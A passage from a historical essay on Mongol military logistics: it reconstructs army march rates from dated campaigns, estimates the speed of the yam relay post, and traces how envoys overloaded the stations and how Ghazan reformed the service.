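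The western campaigns took place in drier conditions. *Drought facilitated the westward expansion of the Mongol Empire in the 1230s* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used tree rings from European Russia and found that 1230–1238 was one of the driest periods there in 1,077 years. The paper argues that drought weakened farming societies and gave the Mongol cavalry hard, flat ground to ride on. The first claim is reasonable, but the second overlooks the horses' need for food. The same study found that vegetation along the Mongol routes grew less in dry years, so Batu's horses would have had firmer ground but less to eat. In the winter campaigns against the Rus', the ground was frozen, so it would have been firm even without a drought.

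### The limits on settled armies

Armies from farming countries could seldom rely on grass. Their land was too valuable to leave as pasture, so they fed their horses on fodder and had to bring it on campaign. Smith puts the load of a two-ox cart at 1,000 to 1,500 lb. One day's feed for a tumen's ponies would fill between 311 and 467 such carts, and ten days' feed more than 3,000, not counting feed for the oxen. A settled army needed fewer carts than this because it had fewer horses and grain is more nourishing than grass. But its oxen walked at 2 mph for about five hours a day, which limited the column to 10 miles.

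According to HistoryNet, most armies marched as one body for safety, and their foraging parties stayed close to it. These armies soon used up the supplies near the road, and the defender could often guess which road they would take. A Mongol army on the steppe could spread out over any good pasture with water.

The Mongols gave up part of this advantage when they needed heavy equipment. Hülegü's siege specialists brought tools, ropes, naphtha and parts for giant crossbows, which probably traveled by ox-wagon and slowed the rest of the army. Even without wagons, the Mongols did not travel much farther in a day than the best armies on foot. Smith gives figures of about 15 miles a day for the ponies and 13 for the army of Alexander the Great, which was famous for its speed.

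## How many miles a day the armies covered

In 1236 a Mongol army took about six months to travel from Mongolia to the Volga. Popular accounts often have Mongol armies riding 60 to 100 miles a day, and even ACOUP, which is careful about how slowly infantry moves, credits them with up to 60 miles a day "over long periods". At 60 miles a day, the army could have reached the Volga in 50 days.

### March rates from dates and distances

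To reconstruct a march rate, a historian finds out when an army left one place and reached another, then divides the distance by the number of days. Smith collects the results for several marches in his study of Hülegü:

| March | Miles a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mongolia to the Volga, 1236 | 16.7 | About 3,000 miles in six months, assuming a start in spring |
| Ghazan's campaign in Syria, 1299–1300 | 15.1 | Smith's own article of 1984 |
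| Campaign of the general Samuqa in north China, 1216–1217 | 14 | A history and campaign map published in 1950 |
| Hülegü to Baghdad, while moving | 5–6 | Average of five legs of the march |
| Hülegü to Baghdad, with halts | About 4 | 4,947 miles in about 1,200 days |
| Nomad migration with flocks | 2–3 | Modern herders, such as a Turkish group that takes six weeks over 200 km |

Smith treats the first figure as about the top speed of a Mongol army, but both the time and the distance behind it are rough. The army reached Bulghar on the Volga by autumn, but the spring departure is an assumption. Five months on the road would give 20 miles a day, and seven months about 14. Smith supports the distance of 3,000 miles by noting that Ulaanbaatar is 2,889 miles from Moscow in a straight line, but Moscow lies more than 400 miles beyond Bulghar. The straight line from Karakorum to Bulghar is closer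 to 2,300 miles, so 3,000 allows for many detours.

An average of 16.7 miles a day also leaves no time for rest. It is slightly more than Smith's normal marching day of 16 miles, and the army would have had to cover it every day for six months. The army may have left earlier than he assumes, taken a shorter route or ridden for longer each day. Some of the men may have started much closer to the Volga, since the lands of Batu's family stretched west from about Lake Balkhash, in what is now Kazakhstan.

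The figures for Samuqa and Ghazan are reassuring because they come from other wars, fought in very different country. Smith gives similar figures elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence. In his review of Amitai-Preiss, he puts the Mongol troops in north-eastern Iran about 1,500 miles and a hundred days from Aleppo, and Aleppo 200 miles and two weeks from Damascus. Those are rates of 15 and 14 miles a day. They seem to be based on estimates of marching time, so they probably assume the usual rate and can't confirm it.

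Three campaigns are a small sample, but a Mongol army moving well probably covered about 14 to 17 miles a day. Merchants traveled just as fast, so the Mongols' achievement was to keep up that pace with tens of thousands of men. Smith notes that Western traders going to China in the fourteenth century averaged 17 miles a day, mostly with horses and camels. An Italian commercial manual of the time allowed 35 to 40 days for camel wagons to cover some 650 miles in Central Asia, or 16 to 18 miles a day, probably with fresh camels along the way.

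### Hülegü's march to Baghdad

Hülegü's army was much slower, and its march is the best evidence for what could hold a Mongol army back. Smith reconstructs it leg by leg:

| Leg | Dates | Miles | Miles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karakorum to Almalyk | October 1254 to about April 1255 | 1,675 | 9.3 |
| Almalyk to Samarkand | Summer 1255, arriving in September or early October | 772 | Start date unknown |
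| Samarkand to the Oxus | November 1255 to 1 January 1256 | 200 | 2.4–3.8 |
| Oxus to Shiburghan | January 1256 | 70 | About 7 |
| Shiburghan to Tun, in eastern Iran | Spring 1256, arriving by 4 May | 530 | Start date unknown |
| Tun to Bistam, in northern Iran | About 20 May to 2 September 1256 | 697 | 6.6 |
| Bistam to Maymun Diz | 2 September to 7 November 1256 | 400 | 6 |
| Qazvin to Dinavar, in western Iran | March to 26 April 1257 | 254 | About 8.5 |
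| Hamadan to Baghdad | 10 November 1257 to 22 January 1258 | 349 | 4.8 |

The distances are approximate and come from modern guidebooks and maps. For the first leg, Smith measured to the modern city of Almaty, which he calls only "fairly near" Almalyk.

The dates cause larger problems. Juvaini says the army left in October 1253. Rashid al-Din gives 1253 in one place and autumn 1254 in another, and Smith prefers the later date. If the army left in 1253, its overall average drops from about 4 miles a day to 3.2. Its average for the first leg drops to about 3, the pace of a migration with sheep, unless Hülegü spent much of the extra year in camp. Rashid al-Din dates the siege of Tun to May 1256, but Juvaini says Hülegü took the town around the end of March. If Juvaini is right, the army averaged between 4 and 5 miles a day from Tun to Bistam.

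Smith's article is not quite consistent either. He works out 9.3 miles a day for the first leg but gives 7 to 8 in his summary. The lower figures would fit an arrival in May or early June instead of April. His figure for the leg from Tun to Bistam also changes, from 6.6 to 7.2.

His figure of 5 to 6 miles a day while moving is probably too low. He seems to have averaged the rates for five legs without weighting them by length, so the 200 miles from Samarkand to the Oxus count as much as the 1,675 miles from Mongolia. The five legs total 3,321 miles in about 484 days, or nearly 7 miles a day. Two of them each include a month's halt, one at Kish, south of Samarkand, and the other at Ustuva. Without those two months, the rate is nearly 8 miles a day, about half of what other Mongol armies managed.

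### What slowed Hülegü down

Long halts took up about 19 of the 39 months between Mongolia and Baghdad. The army spent three or four months on the pastures near Almalyk, nearly forty days at Samarkand and a month at Kish. Snow held it at Shiburghan for perhaps two months, and it grazed at Ustuva for another month. The siege of Maymun Diz and the winter that followed took about four months.

The longest delay came in 1257. Hülegü reached Dinavar on 26 April, on his way to Baghdad, then turned back north to Tabriz. He came to Hamadan in July, returned to Tabriz, was in Hamadan again on 21 September, and did not leave for Baghdad until November. Smith thinks Hülegü had discovered how hot Iraq was in summer, which was dangerous for the ponies. The total of 4,947 miles leaves out these trips to Tabriz, so Hülegü himself traveled a good deal farther.

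Hülegü used some of the halts to build up his army. He seems to have left Mongolia with about one tumen, after sending 12,000 men ahead. In Central Asia he passed nomads in their winter quarters, where they had their families with them and could not easily escape conscription. At Kish he and the Mongol governor of Iran ordered local rulers as far away as Anatolia to provide soldiers, weapons and food. He had five tumens by the time he reached Bistam, and fifteen commanders took part in the attack on Baghdad. If each led a tumen, as Smith supposes, the army had a nominal strength of 150,000. If Hülegü had marched without halting at 16 miles a day, he would have arrived with far fewer men.

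Hülegü also held many parties, but they explain less of the delay than they seem to. At Samarkand the governor received him in a tent of gold brocade, and Juvaini describes "constant merrymaking and revelry". A tent at Shiburghan had a thousand pegs. Hülegü held a nine-day victory feast after Maymun Diz fell and a week of banquets for the Mongolian New Year. Several of these parties were also meetings with the officials and rulers who were supplying the army, and the snow would have kept it at Shiburghan anyway. The sources report no more banquets after March 1257, yet the last leg to Baghdad was one of the slowest.

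The army was slow even when it was moving, which the halts can't explain. Smith offers two explanations, a shortage of spare ponies and the ox-wagons of the siege train. Either would have held the army to about the 9 miles a day it covered on the faster legs, so we can't tell from the march rate which is right.

There is better evidence for the wagons, because Hülegü certainly brought his Chinese siege specialists and their equipment. A cart drawn by two oxen could carry as much as three to five camels could. It could carry seven people, who would have needed at least 21 ponies to ride. But not everyone had to travel at the speed of the wagons. According to HistoryNet, the written sources follow Hülegü's own force, while other parts of the army moved separately.

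The siege train slowed the march, but faster sieges made up for some of the lost time. Chinggis Khan had taken a tumen of siege specialists to Central Asia, but they failed to take the castle of Ashiyar. Smith thinks they had the older type of catapult, which needed up to 250 men pulling on ropes. Hülegü's specialists had catapults powered by a falling weight, which 10 to 15 men could operate. They built these at Maymun Diz in six days, partly from local trees, and the castle surrendered two days later. At Baghdad the caliph surrendered nine days after the attack began.

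### The ride to Pest

Mongol forces sometimes covered 60 miles in a day. A famous case, and a likely source of the popular figure, is an advance force's ride across Hungary in March 1241. This was a burst rate, which a detachment can keep up for only a few days.

The dates come from Master Roger's letter, in the edition *Anonymus and Master Roger*. The count palatine, King Béla's chief officer, was guarding the Carpathian pass through which the main Mongol army came, most likely the Verecke pass. He fought the Mongols there on 12 March and lost almost all his men. By Friday 15 March the Mongols were half a day from Pest, where Béla was gathering his army. The editors put the ride at 300 km in three days:

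300 km ÷ 3 days = 100 km, or 62 miles, a day

The distance is about right, if anything a little short. The Verecke pass is about 340 km from Pest in a straight line. Roger describes the town of Vác as half a day from Pest, and the editors put it some 40 km from modern Budapest. Subtracting that leaves about 300 km. But the riders can't have followed a straight line through the mountains and across the rivers. If their route was a fifth longer, they covered 75 miles a day.

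The time is less certain, because Roger gives dates without hours. If the riders left the pass early on 12 March and arrived late on the 15th, they had nearly four days and averaged about 47 miles a day over the 300 km, which was still very fast. At a walk, 62 miles would take more than fifteen hours, so the men must have trotted for much of the way and changed horses often.

Roger, who mistakenly thought Batu led the ride, also says Batu had left his household behind and brought only a few warriors to the pass. The editors conclude that this was an advance detachment, "surely not the entire army". The chronicler Thomas of Spalato, whom they quote, says Batu sent men with axes ahead of the main army to cut down forests, lay roads and clear the obstacles at the border. The main army had to wait for this work, so it couldn't have covered 60 miles a day.

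The main army did not need to move quickly. It fought the Hungarians near Muhi on 11 April, thirty days after the Mongols took the pass, which was only about 190 km away. An average of 4 miles a day would have been enough. That figure can't be taken as the army's march rate, because it may have arrived early or gone farther west first.

The small force still moved so fast that Béla learned he had lost the pass at about the time the enemy appeared. According to Sebők (2024), in *The Mongol Invasion of Hungary in 1241–1242*, the palatine galloped day and night and reached Pest three days after his defeat, with the first Mongol skirmishers close behind. But Béla had known since about Christmas that the Mongols were attacking the lands across the border, so HistoryNet exaggerates when it says that their "blinding speed" left their victims without any advance warning.

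### Column length and settled armies

An important reason large infantry armies usually made only 8 to 12 miles a day was the length of the column. ACOUP gives the example of an American Civil War brigade of 3,000 men marching five abreast on a narrow road. At five feet per row, the men take up 3,000 feet, or about 4,000 with gaps between the regiments, and sixty wagons take up another 4,000. The whole column is about a mile and a half long, and the last man waits nearly an hour before he can set off.

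A column of 10,000 men is about five miles long, so the men at the back wait two to three hours before they can set off. In the evening the men at the front have to stop early so that those at the back can reach the same camp before dark. A smaller force loses less time. In guidance from the 1950s, the US Army expected units of up to about 800 men to march 15 to 20 miles in eight hours on good roads. By that standard, a small body of infantry could keep up with a Mongol army for a day.

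On a narrow road the Mongols would have had an even worse problem, because a full tumen had some 50,000 ponies. The following table allows 12 feet of road for each row of ponies, a round figure chosen for illustration, and a walking speed of 4 mph:

| Ponies abreast | Length of column | Time to pass one point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 miles | 5.7 hours |
| 20 | 5.7 miles | 1.4 hours |
| 100 | 1.1 miles | 17 minutes |

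If the tumen's ponies marched five abreast, the last would still be waiting to leave when the first had finished their four-hour march. On open steppe the tumen could spread out enough that the delay hardly mattered. In mountains or forest it had to go more slowly or divide among several routes, as Hülegü's army did on its way to Maymun Diz.

The Mongols averaged 14 to 17 miles a day, about 1.2 to 2.1 times the 8 to 12 miles of an ordinary infantry army. This may slightly understate their advantage, because the Mongol figures are averages over whole campaigns, while the infantry figures are for a normal day's march. The Mongols had a similar advantage in short bursts. Infantry on a forced march could sometimes cover about 35 miles in a day, compared with 62 for the riders who reached Pest, but the infantry soon wore itself out.

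Even a modest advantage in daily mileage adds up over a long distance. Over 600 miles, an army that makes 15 miles a day instead of 10 arrives twenty days sooner, and the defender has twenty fewer days of warning.

Keeping up the pace for months mattered more than covering extra miles on any one day. A settled state's army that could march 12 or 13 miles a day could seldom keep that up for half a year across grassland, because it needed fodder. Even with unlimited supplies, an army covering 10 miles a day would have taken ten months to complete the march of 1236 and reached the Volga in midwinter.

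## The yam: how messages crossed the empire and what the service cost

The yam was the relay post of the Mongol Empire. Official travelers changed horses at its stations, and a letter could probably go six to thirteen times as far in a day as the army that marched to the Volga in 1236. But the service was expensive, and by the 1290s envoys crowded the stations in Iran so badly that urgent messengers often could not get horses.

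### Stations, keepers and tablets

Each station had keepers, called *jamchi*, who looked after the horses and fed the travelers. Historian Hodong Kim's *The Postal Relay System in Western Asia under the Mongol Rule* (2022), the fullest recent study of the yam in Iran, cites an edict that Hülegü's son Abaqa issued for envoys from the pope. Abaqa told officials and station keepers to give the envoys horses, drinks, bread and broth. He addressed the same order to postal inspectors, road patrols and boatmen, who also kept the routes working. William of Rubruck, a Flemish friar, traveled to Mongolia in 1253. His *Travels of William de Rubruquis into Tartary, about the year 1253* describes a new village on the Volga whose Russian and Mongol residents ferried messengers to and from Batu's court.

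A traveler proved his right to horses and food with a tablet called a paiza. High-ranking officials also carried one as a sign of authority. When Ögedei made the Uyghur administrator Körgüz governor of western Asia, he gave him a written order and a paiza.

The best-recorded routes ran between Karakorum and northern China. Rashid al-Din counted 37 stations there, one every five *farsang*. The farsang was a Persian unit of about 6 km, so the stations stood some 30 km apart, and a different unit of a thousand protected each one. Chinese records give a larger total because they cover three routes:

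| Route | Stations |
|---|---|
| Wagon route | 57 |
| Horse route | 38 |
| Secret route | 24 |
| Total | 119 |

Rashid al-Din names two routes. One was called the *bayan yam*, and because *bayan* is the Mongolian word for wealth, Kim suggests that this route carried goods for the palace.

The 30 km spacing can't be right for every route. Karakorum is about 1,350 km from Beijing in a straight line, and the horse route's 38 stations would cover only 1,140 km at that spacing. Either the route ended short of Beijing or its stations were farther apart. If the secret route reached Beijing, its 24 stations must have averaged more than 55 km apart, which is a long way for one horse to carry an urgent message.

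Some of the yam's everyday paperwork also survives. Vér (2016), in *The postal system of the Mongol Empire in northeastern Turkestan*, edits 68 documents in Uyghur and Mongolian from the region around Turfan, in present-day north-western China, including 24 orders for provisions and 18 lists and registers about post animals. These documents are useful because the people who wrote them ran the service, while Juvaini and Rashid al-Din described it for rulers.

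### When the Mongols built it

The official history of the Yuan, the Mongol dynasty in China, dates the first station to 1229, when the princes gathered to make Ögedei Great Khan. According to the *Secret History*, Ögedei wanted to stop messengers from wandering among the population. He ordered each unit of a thousand to provide station masters and horse keepers, and told messengers to keep to the line of stations unless their business was urgent. His brother Chagadai built stations in Central Asia that joined Ögedei's to Batu's, so the route crossed the steppe from east to west.

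Western Asia got its stations about ten years later. Körgüz reached the city of Tus, in north-eastern Iran, in November or December 1239 and set up stations soon afterwards. Kim thinks these linked Tus to the existing lines in Central Asia and on the Kipchak steppe, but finds no source that mentions stations farther west at that date.

The invasion of Khwarazm and the ride around the Caspian (1219–1223) therefore came before the full network. Envoys in those years took horses and supplies from the people along the road. Juvaini notes that once there were stations, "messengers need make no long detour in order to obtain fresh mounts", which suggests that earlier messengers often did. A messenger leaving an army could presumably take several of the soldiers' ponies, but they would have tired at about the same time. After that, his speed depended on how soon he found a village or a herd with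 horses to spare.

Qalam's *Passports, Inns, and Express Delivery in the Thirteenth Century* follows the historian Adam Silverstein in crediting the yam to Chinggis Khan rather than Ögedei, and adds that a post already operated in some parts of Chinggis's new empire. Both dates can be right if Chinggis used what he found and Ögedei turned it into a system. The Jin dynasty in northern China, for example, had opened an express post in 1206. Its runners wore belts hung with bells and covered 300 *li* a day, about 150 km. The Mongols could have taken over parts of this service after they invaded in 1211, but it would not have helped Jebe and Sübe'etei in the Caucasus.

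### How fast a relay can go

A relay's average speed depends on the distance between stations, the speed of the horses and the time each change takes:

average speed = d ÷ (d ÷ v + t)

Here d is the length of a stage, v is the riding speed and t is the time lost at each station. Suppose the stations are 30 km apart, the horses trot at 15 km/h and a change takes five minutes, or 0.083 hours:

30 ÷ (30 ÷ 15 + 0.083) = 14.4 km/h

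That comes to about 345 km in 24 hours, or 170 km in a twelve-hour day. The next table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time:

| Stage | Riding speed | Time at each station | Average speed | Distance in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 15 km/h | 5 minutes | 14.4 km/h | 345 km |
| 18 km | 15 km/h | 5 minutes | 14.0 km/h | 337 km |
| 45 km | 15 km/h | 5 minutes | 14.6 km/h | 350 km |
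| 30 km | 10 km/h | 5 minutes | 9.7 km/h | 234 km |
| 30 km | 20 km/h | 5 minutes | 18.9 km/h | 455 km |
| 30 km | 15 km/h | 1 hour | 10.0 km/h | 240 km |
| 30 km | 15 km/h | 6 hours | 3.8 km/h | 90 km |

The length of the stage makes little difference by itself. Shorter stages even add a little time, because the rider changes horses more often. They help because a horse can go faster over 18 km than over 45, which the formula reflects only if v goes up as d goes down. Waiting for horses slows a messenger much more. A messenger who waits six hours for a horse at every station covers about a quarter of the normal distance, however good the horses are.

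Later relay services suggest these figures are about right. The Pony Express carried mail 1,966 miles across the American West in ten days, according to Ancient Pages' *Struggle To Get Mail On Time Has Lasted More Than 5,000 Years* (2017). That is 316 km a day, or 13.2 km/h around the clock.

The post carts of the Cape Colony, in southern Africa, were slower than their reported speed suggests. *Species Extinction, Infrastructure Development and Epidemics*, a study of horse disease in the colony, reports that they traveled non-stop at 7 to 10 miles an hour and changed horses about every 20 miles. At 7 miles an hour, a 326-mile journey would have taken less than two days, but an 1857 advertisement cited in the study gave three and a half days, or 150 km a day. The carts must have stopped for many hours or traveled well below 7 miles an hour for much of the way. Carts are slower than riders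 on a bad road, but the gap between the reported and advertised speeds is a reason to treat 345 km as what a relay could do when everything worked, and 170 km as a safer guess for ordinary service.

### Testing the medieval figures

Medieval writers give several speeds for Mongol couriers. Some rode and others ran. In the passage of Marco Polo that Think Orange reproduces, the horse stations stand every 25 miles, with a small fort for runners every three miles in between. As many as forty houses surround each fort, and the runners wear bells so that people can hear them coming. Zheng Sixiao, a Chinese writer loyal to the Song dynasty that the Mongols overthrew, described "falcon envoys" who passed eight or nine stations in 24 hours, with 90 li between stations. For Iran there are figures from Rashid al-Din and from the historian Vassaf:

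| Writer and type of courier | Claim | Distance in 24 hours | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid al-Din, riders | 60 farsang a day | 360 km | 15 km/h |
| Zheng Sixiao, riders | 8–9 stations a day | 360–405 km | 15–17 km/h |
| Marco Polo, riders | 250 miles a day | 400 km | 17 km/h |
| Marco Polo, most urgent riders | 300 miles a day | 480 km | 20 km/h |
| Vassaf, riders | Over 1,000 farsang a week | Over 850 km | Over 35 km/h |
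| Rashid al-Din, runners | 30 farsang a day | 180 km | 7.5 km/h |
| Vassaf, runners | 40 farsang a day | 240 km | 10 km/h |

Zheng's figures are based on a li of about half a kilometer. Kim gives the top of his range as 450 km, but nine stages of 90 li come to 405 km.

Rashid al-Din's figure of 360 km a day is believable if the relay ran all night. He says that Ghazan put stations every three farsang, or 18 km, along the main roads. A courier would change horses twenty times in a day, and at five minutes each the changes would take an hour and forty minutes. He would have to average 16 km/h for the rest of the 24 hours, and each horse would have to keep that up for a little over an hour.

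It could do so only if the riders changed too. The friar Odoric of Pordenone, who visited China in the 1320s, describes the handover in a passage on the Digital Silk Road Project's website. The rider blew a horn as he neared a station, and another messenger got ready, took the letter and rode on while the first man rested.

Marco Polo's 250 miles a day is also possible, but only for a relay of this kind on good roads. With five-minute changes every 25 miles, the horses would have to average 17 km/h for 24 hours. The 300 miles is much harder to accept because it requires an average of 21 km/h, day and night. Ancient Pages describes men running ahead with torches on moonless nights. Few men could run at 21 km/h for even a few kilometers, so a courier who needed a torchbearer could hardly have kept to that speed.

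Vassaf's figure of a thousand farsang a week is impossible, and it contradicts his own statement elsewhere that riders were expected to cover 60 farsang in 24 hours, or 420 in a week. Kim repeats the figure with an exclamation mark. Odoric also exaggerates when he says that the emperor received news in one day from places thirty days' journey away. Even if a day's journey was only 20 km, the news would have had to travel 600 km in a day.

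The speeds reported for the runners are plausible. Ghazan kept two runners at each station, so a man could run 18 km and hand over the message. At the speed Rashid al-Din gives, that would take two hours and 24 minutes. At Vassaf's, it would take an hour and 48 minutes, which a trained runner could manage on a decent road. In China the stages for runners were much shorter, between 10 and 25 li, or 5 to 12 km.

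The Persian writers were probably recording a standard that the government set for its couriers. Vassaf describes how officials enforced it. Each courier carried a note with his name and the place, date and time of his departure, so that the keeper at the next station could tell whether he was late. The keeper drew a circle with a line through it, vertical if the courier was on time and horizontal if he was more than an hour late. The check suggests that the government took the standard seriously and that couriers sometimes missed it.

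By Rashid al-Din's standard, news from the eastern frontier could reach the capital, Tabriz, in three to four days. Kim regards a geographical work of 1340 as confirmation, because it puts the north-eastern city of Nishapur 234 farsang (about 1,400 km) from Tabriz. A courier making 60 farsang a day would cover that in 3.9 days. But the work confirms only the distance, and nobody has produced a dated letter that made the journey in that time.

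### From the Volga to Karakorum

Smith puts the northern road from Mongolia to the Volga at about 3,000 miles, or 4,800 km. The table shows how long a message would need over that distance and compares it with journeys that people really made:

| Message or traveler | Distance per day | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Marco Polo's 250 miles a day | 400 km | 12 |
| Relay riding day and night | 345 km | 14 |
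| Relay riding twelve hours a day | 170 km | 28 |
| Rubruck's return, 1254 | 69 km | 70 |
| Rubruck's outward journey, 1253 | 47 km | 102 |
| Carpini's outward journey, 1246 | 46 km | 105 |
| Mongol army, 1236 | 27 km | About 180 |

The daily distances for the two friars are rough, because they set out from Batu's camp, not from Bulghar, and Rubruck went a long way south before turning east. Their dates are much better. Rubruck dated his journey by church feasts, which Zharkikh converts to calendar dates in *Chronology*. Rubruck left Batu on 16 September 1253 and reached the camp of the Great Khan Möngke on 27 December. On the way home he took "two months and ten days" and arrived at Batu's camp exactly a year after leaving it. Carpini set out from Batu's camp on 8 April 1246 and reached the Great Khan's camp near Karakorum on 22 July.

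Both men traveled with official help, and Carpini got fresh horses several times a day, yet they covered less than twice as much ground per day as the army. One reason is that they had to sleep, while a letter could go on with another rider. They also stopped along the way. Rubruck rested for twelve days in the town of Cailac, south of Lake Balkhash, and his party did not begin to hurry until 6 December. He went almost 50% faster on the return journey. The friars' journeys are therefore a good guide to the speed of envoys but not of letters.

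A letter probably took between two and four weeks. Two weeks would have required stations along the whole route, with riders ready at night. The Persian evidence for such service comes from Ghazan's reign, half a century after Batu's campaigns, and from roads less than a third as long. Four weeks is the safer estimate for the 1240s, and winter or a missing station could have made the journey longer.

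A commander on the Volga who asked the Great Khan for instructions would have waited four weeks for an answer at the best speed and eight at the slower speed, not counting the time the Great Khan took to decide. An army in enemy country could meet several new situations while it waited, so its generals had to make most decisions about the fighting themselves. The yam was more useful for matters that could wait a month or two, such as appointing governors, raising troops for the next year or arranging supplies. Express messengers carried Hülegü's orders for soldiers and weapons to local rulers.

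### Who paid for the stations

In most places the people who lived near the stations paid for them. Juvaini says that the Mongols used a census to divide the cost and made each pair of tumens supply one station. Here a tumen was a tax unit as well as a military one, so nominally 20,000 men supported each station.

In northern China certain families became postal households, which had to supply the stations in return for relief from other taxes. A decree of 1238 required one horse from every four such households on an older census and one from every eight on a newer one. Ordinary households owed only one horse for every 134 or 268. Each postal household gave more than thirty times as much toward horses as an ordinary one, though the tax relief may have made up for it. Hülegü seems to have used a similar arrangement in the west. An Armenian writer reports that he took one man from each small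 village and two from each large one, freed them from taxes and told them to give Mongol travelers only "bread and broth".

Even with these contributions, envoys took whatever else they wanted. In 1251 Arghun Aqa, who governed western Asia after Körgüz, asked Möngke to replace the many irregular demands with a single tax called the *qubchur*. Each person would pay one to ten dinars a year, depending on his wealth. The money would cover forced labor, the stations and the travel expenses of envoys. Möngke agreed, and after a census Arghun Aqa set the rate at seventy dinars for every ten people.

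Each person paid a little under 200 grams of silver, by Kim's conversion. Kim calls this similar to the tax in northern China, which started at about 240 grams and later fell to 160. But the Chinese tax was charged per household, so a family in Iran with two taxpayers would have paid considerably more than a Chinese family.

By 1258, the stations, levies of men and army supplies for Hülegü's war had cost more than the tax brought in. Arghun Aqa met Hülegü that year and raised the top rate from ten dinars to five hundred, while the poorest taxpayers still owed one. The sources don't separate the cost of the stations from that of the army, and Kim finds no record of whether the rate came down after the war.

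The Yuan government ran into the same shortage in China. In 1264 it exempted each postal household from grain tax on up to four *qing* of land, about 27 hectares, but the households still could not keep up. From about 1281 the government paid for the travelers' food and left the households to supply the horses. This may have helped them little, because local officials embezzled most of the money and made the households cover the shortfall.

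### How envoys clogged the stations

Rashid al-Din says the system was in chaos by the time Ghazan took power in Iran in 1295. Almost anyone of rank could send an envoy. Princes, the ruler's wives and army officers did, as did falconers, leopard hunters and grooms. People even sent envoys in disputes over inheritances or over who should head a village. According to Rashid al-Din, envoys outnumbered caravans and other travelers on the roads, and five thousand horses at every station would not have been enough for them.

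Envoys on important missions then had to compete for horses with people on private errands. They began to bring armed escorts, usually two or three hundred men, even for minor business, and sometimes as many as a thousand. Each escort needed food and mounts, which made the shortage worse. Some envoys hired thieves and ruffians to ride with them. Robbers stole decrees and paizas and posed as envoys to plunder the stations. They also took the post horses and sold them. A keeper could not easily tell a real envoy from a false one, because the ruler's wives and ministers issued many kinds of paiza on their own authority.

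Local governors had little reason to stop any of this. Many were tax farmers, who promised the treasury a fixed sum and collected the taxes themselves. They could deduct the cost of envoys and stations from what they owed. Each new envoy gave them an excuse to collect the qubchur again. Rashid al-Din claims they did so ten times a year, and in some places twenty or thirty. He also says a governor "would rejoice" when envoys arrived. The governor spent part of the money on supplies, kept part and gave some to other officials so they would support his false accounts. When several parties arrived together, he let them bid against one another for supplies.

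Villagers paid for the envoys' travel and the governor's profit, while those who sent envoys paid little or nothing. This helps explain why traffic grew until the stations could not handle it.

As with the supply of arms, Rashid al-Din had reason to exaggerate the disorder before Ghazan's reforms. Kim accepts his account with the reservation "if we can believe" it. The figure of five thousand horses is clearly rhetorical. But the abuses are plausible, because Juvaini had described envoys seizing supplies half a century earlier, and officials in China were stealing postal money too.

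### Ghazan's permits

Ghazan first ordered stations to provide horses only to envoys who carried a letter with his signature or golden seal. Scribes had kept the key to the box of royal seals, but Ghazan now had the seals locked away so that nobody could use them without his permission.

A rule this strict could have blocked urgent news from the frontier, since a commander under attack had no time to ask for a signature. Ghazan therefore gave commanders sealed permits in advance, to hand to messengers in an emergency. Each permit stated how many horses the bearer could take, from one to four. Local officials had a different permit, which had a black seal and listed the places where the journey began and ended.

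Ghazan also canceled the existing paizas and issued new ones:

- The highest officials received a large round paiza with a lion's head and the owner's name, which they had to give back when they left office.
- Officials of middle rank received a smaller one with the owner's name and a special mark.
- Express messengers carried a long copper paiza with a moon at the top. A senior frontier commander kept five of these and a middle-ranking one kept three.

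A stolen paiza was less useful to a robber if it carried someone else's name. Ghazan also made the villagers nearest to a robbery responsible for catching the robbers.

Ghazan also separated urgent messages from ordinary travel. Ordinary envoys received cash from the treasury for their food and could no longer take post horses. They had to buy any animals they needed, and Ghazan ordered that "under no circumstances was the word ulagh to be uttered" (*ulagh* meant a post horse). The express stations served only urgent missions. Most stood far from towns and villages and kept fifteen well-fed horses.

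The permits mattered because each station had only fifteen horses. If each horse could make one outward trip a day, a station could serve fifteen single couriers but only three parties with permits for four horses. An escort of three hundred men would have needed the horses of twenty stations. Even this small service required 78 stations, 1,170 horses and 156 runners on the road from Nishapur to Tabriz, with one station every three farsang.

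Ghazan still had to take away the governors' profit. He sent scribes to survey the villages, kept the tax registers near Tabriz and had the treasury send each village a bill. Officials engraved the amounts on stone or metal plates and put these up at village entrances and mosques, where people could check what they owed. These changes went well beyond the post, but without them governors could have kept inventing envoys' expenses.

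The reform clearly had some effect, because Vassaf also describes the stations, the couriers and the standard of 60 farsang. He was probably not just copying Rashid al-Din, since he puts the stations four farsang apart rather than Rashid al-Din's three and gives the runners a higher speed. It is harder to tell how well the new rules worked. Rashid al-Din says that road guards stopped extorting money from caravans within two years, but he was praising his own government.

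### Where the reform came from

Silverstein and Kim disagree about the model for these changes. In *Postal Systems in the Pre-Modern Islamic World* (2007), as Kim reports it, Silverstein argues that Ghazan returned to an older Near Eastern tradition in which the government paid for the post. He thinks the closest model was the *barid*, the post of the Mongols' Mamluk enemies in Egypt and Syria. He concedes that the use of runners seems Chinese in origin.

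Kim points to China as the model instead. The Yuan government had used runners since 1261. In 1282 it issued permits for a set number of horses, between two and five, and by the 1280s it was already paying for food at its stations. Ghazan's court could have learned of these practices from Bolad Chingsang, a former Yuan minister who had come to Iran as an envoy, stayed and helped Rashid al-Din with his history. Kim adds that the older post of the caliphs had a different purpose, which was to gather intelligence for the ruler. It had far fewer stations and lacked the horses, food and beds that the Mongols provided for travelers. Most scholars also think that the Mamluks had copied the Mongols.

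Kim's case is stronger on the permits than on government funding. The permits are very similar in the two countries, and Bolad could have described them in person. Kim argues that the Yuan government began to pay because the postal households could no longer bear the cost, but the same problem could have led Ghazan to the same solution without a Yuan model.

Two of Kim's other arguments are also doubtful. He thinks Ghazan was too proud to imitate the Mamluks, but rulers often copy enemies who have beaten them. He also suggests that the Mongols may have introduced runners to western Asia. But an earlier Persian vizier, Nizam al-Mulk, mentioned a courier who covered 50 farsang, about 300 km, in 24 hours, and used a word that normally means a runner. Silverstein suspects that this courier rode a horse, since no man could run so far in a day. A relay of fresh runners, however, would need to average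 only 12.5 km/h, so western Asia may have had relay runners before the Mongols arrived.

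## How separate columns arrived together: Khwarazm 1219-1220 and Iran 1256

When Chinggis Khan invaded Khwarazm in 1219, the full yam network did not yet exist. Two of the forces he sent out had targets about 600 km apart. A messenger riding soldiers' ponies at 100 km a day would have needed six days to travel between them and six more to bring back an answer. In those twelve days, an army marching 25 km a day could have moved 300 km. Messengers were too slow to direct the columns, so the commanders had to know before they parted what each would do.

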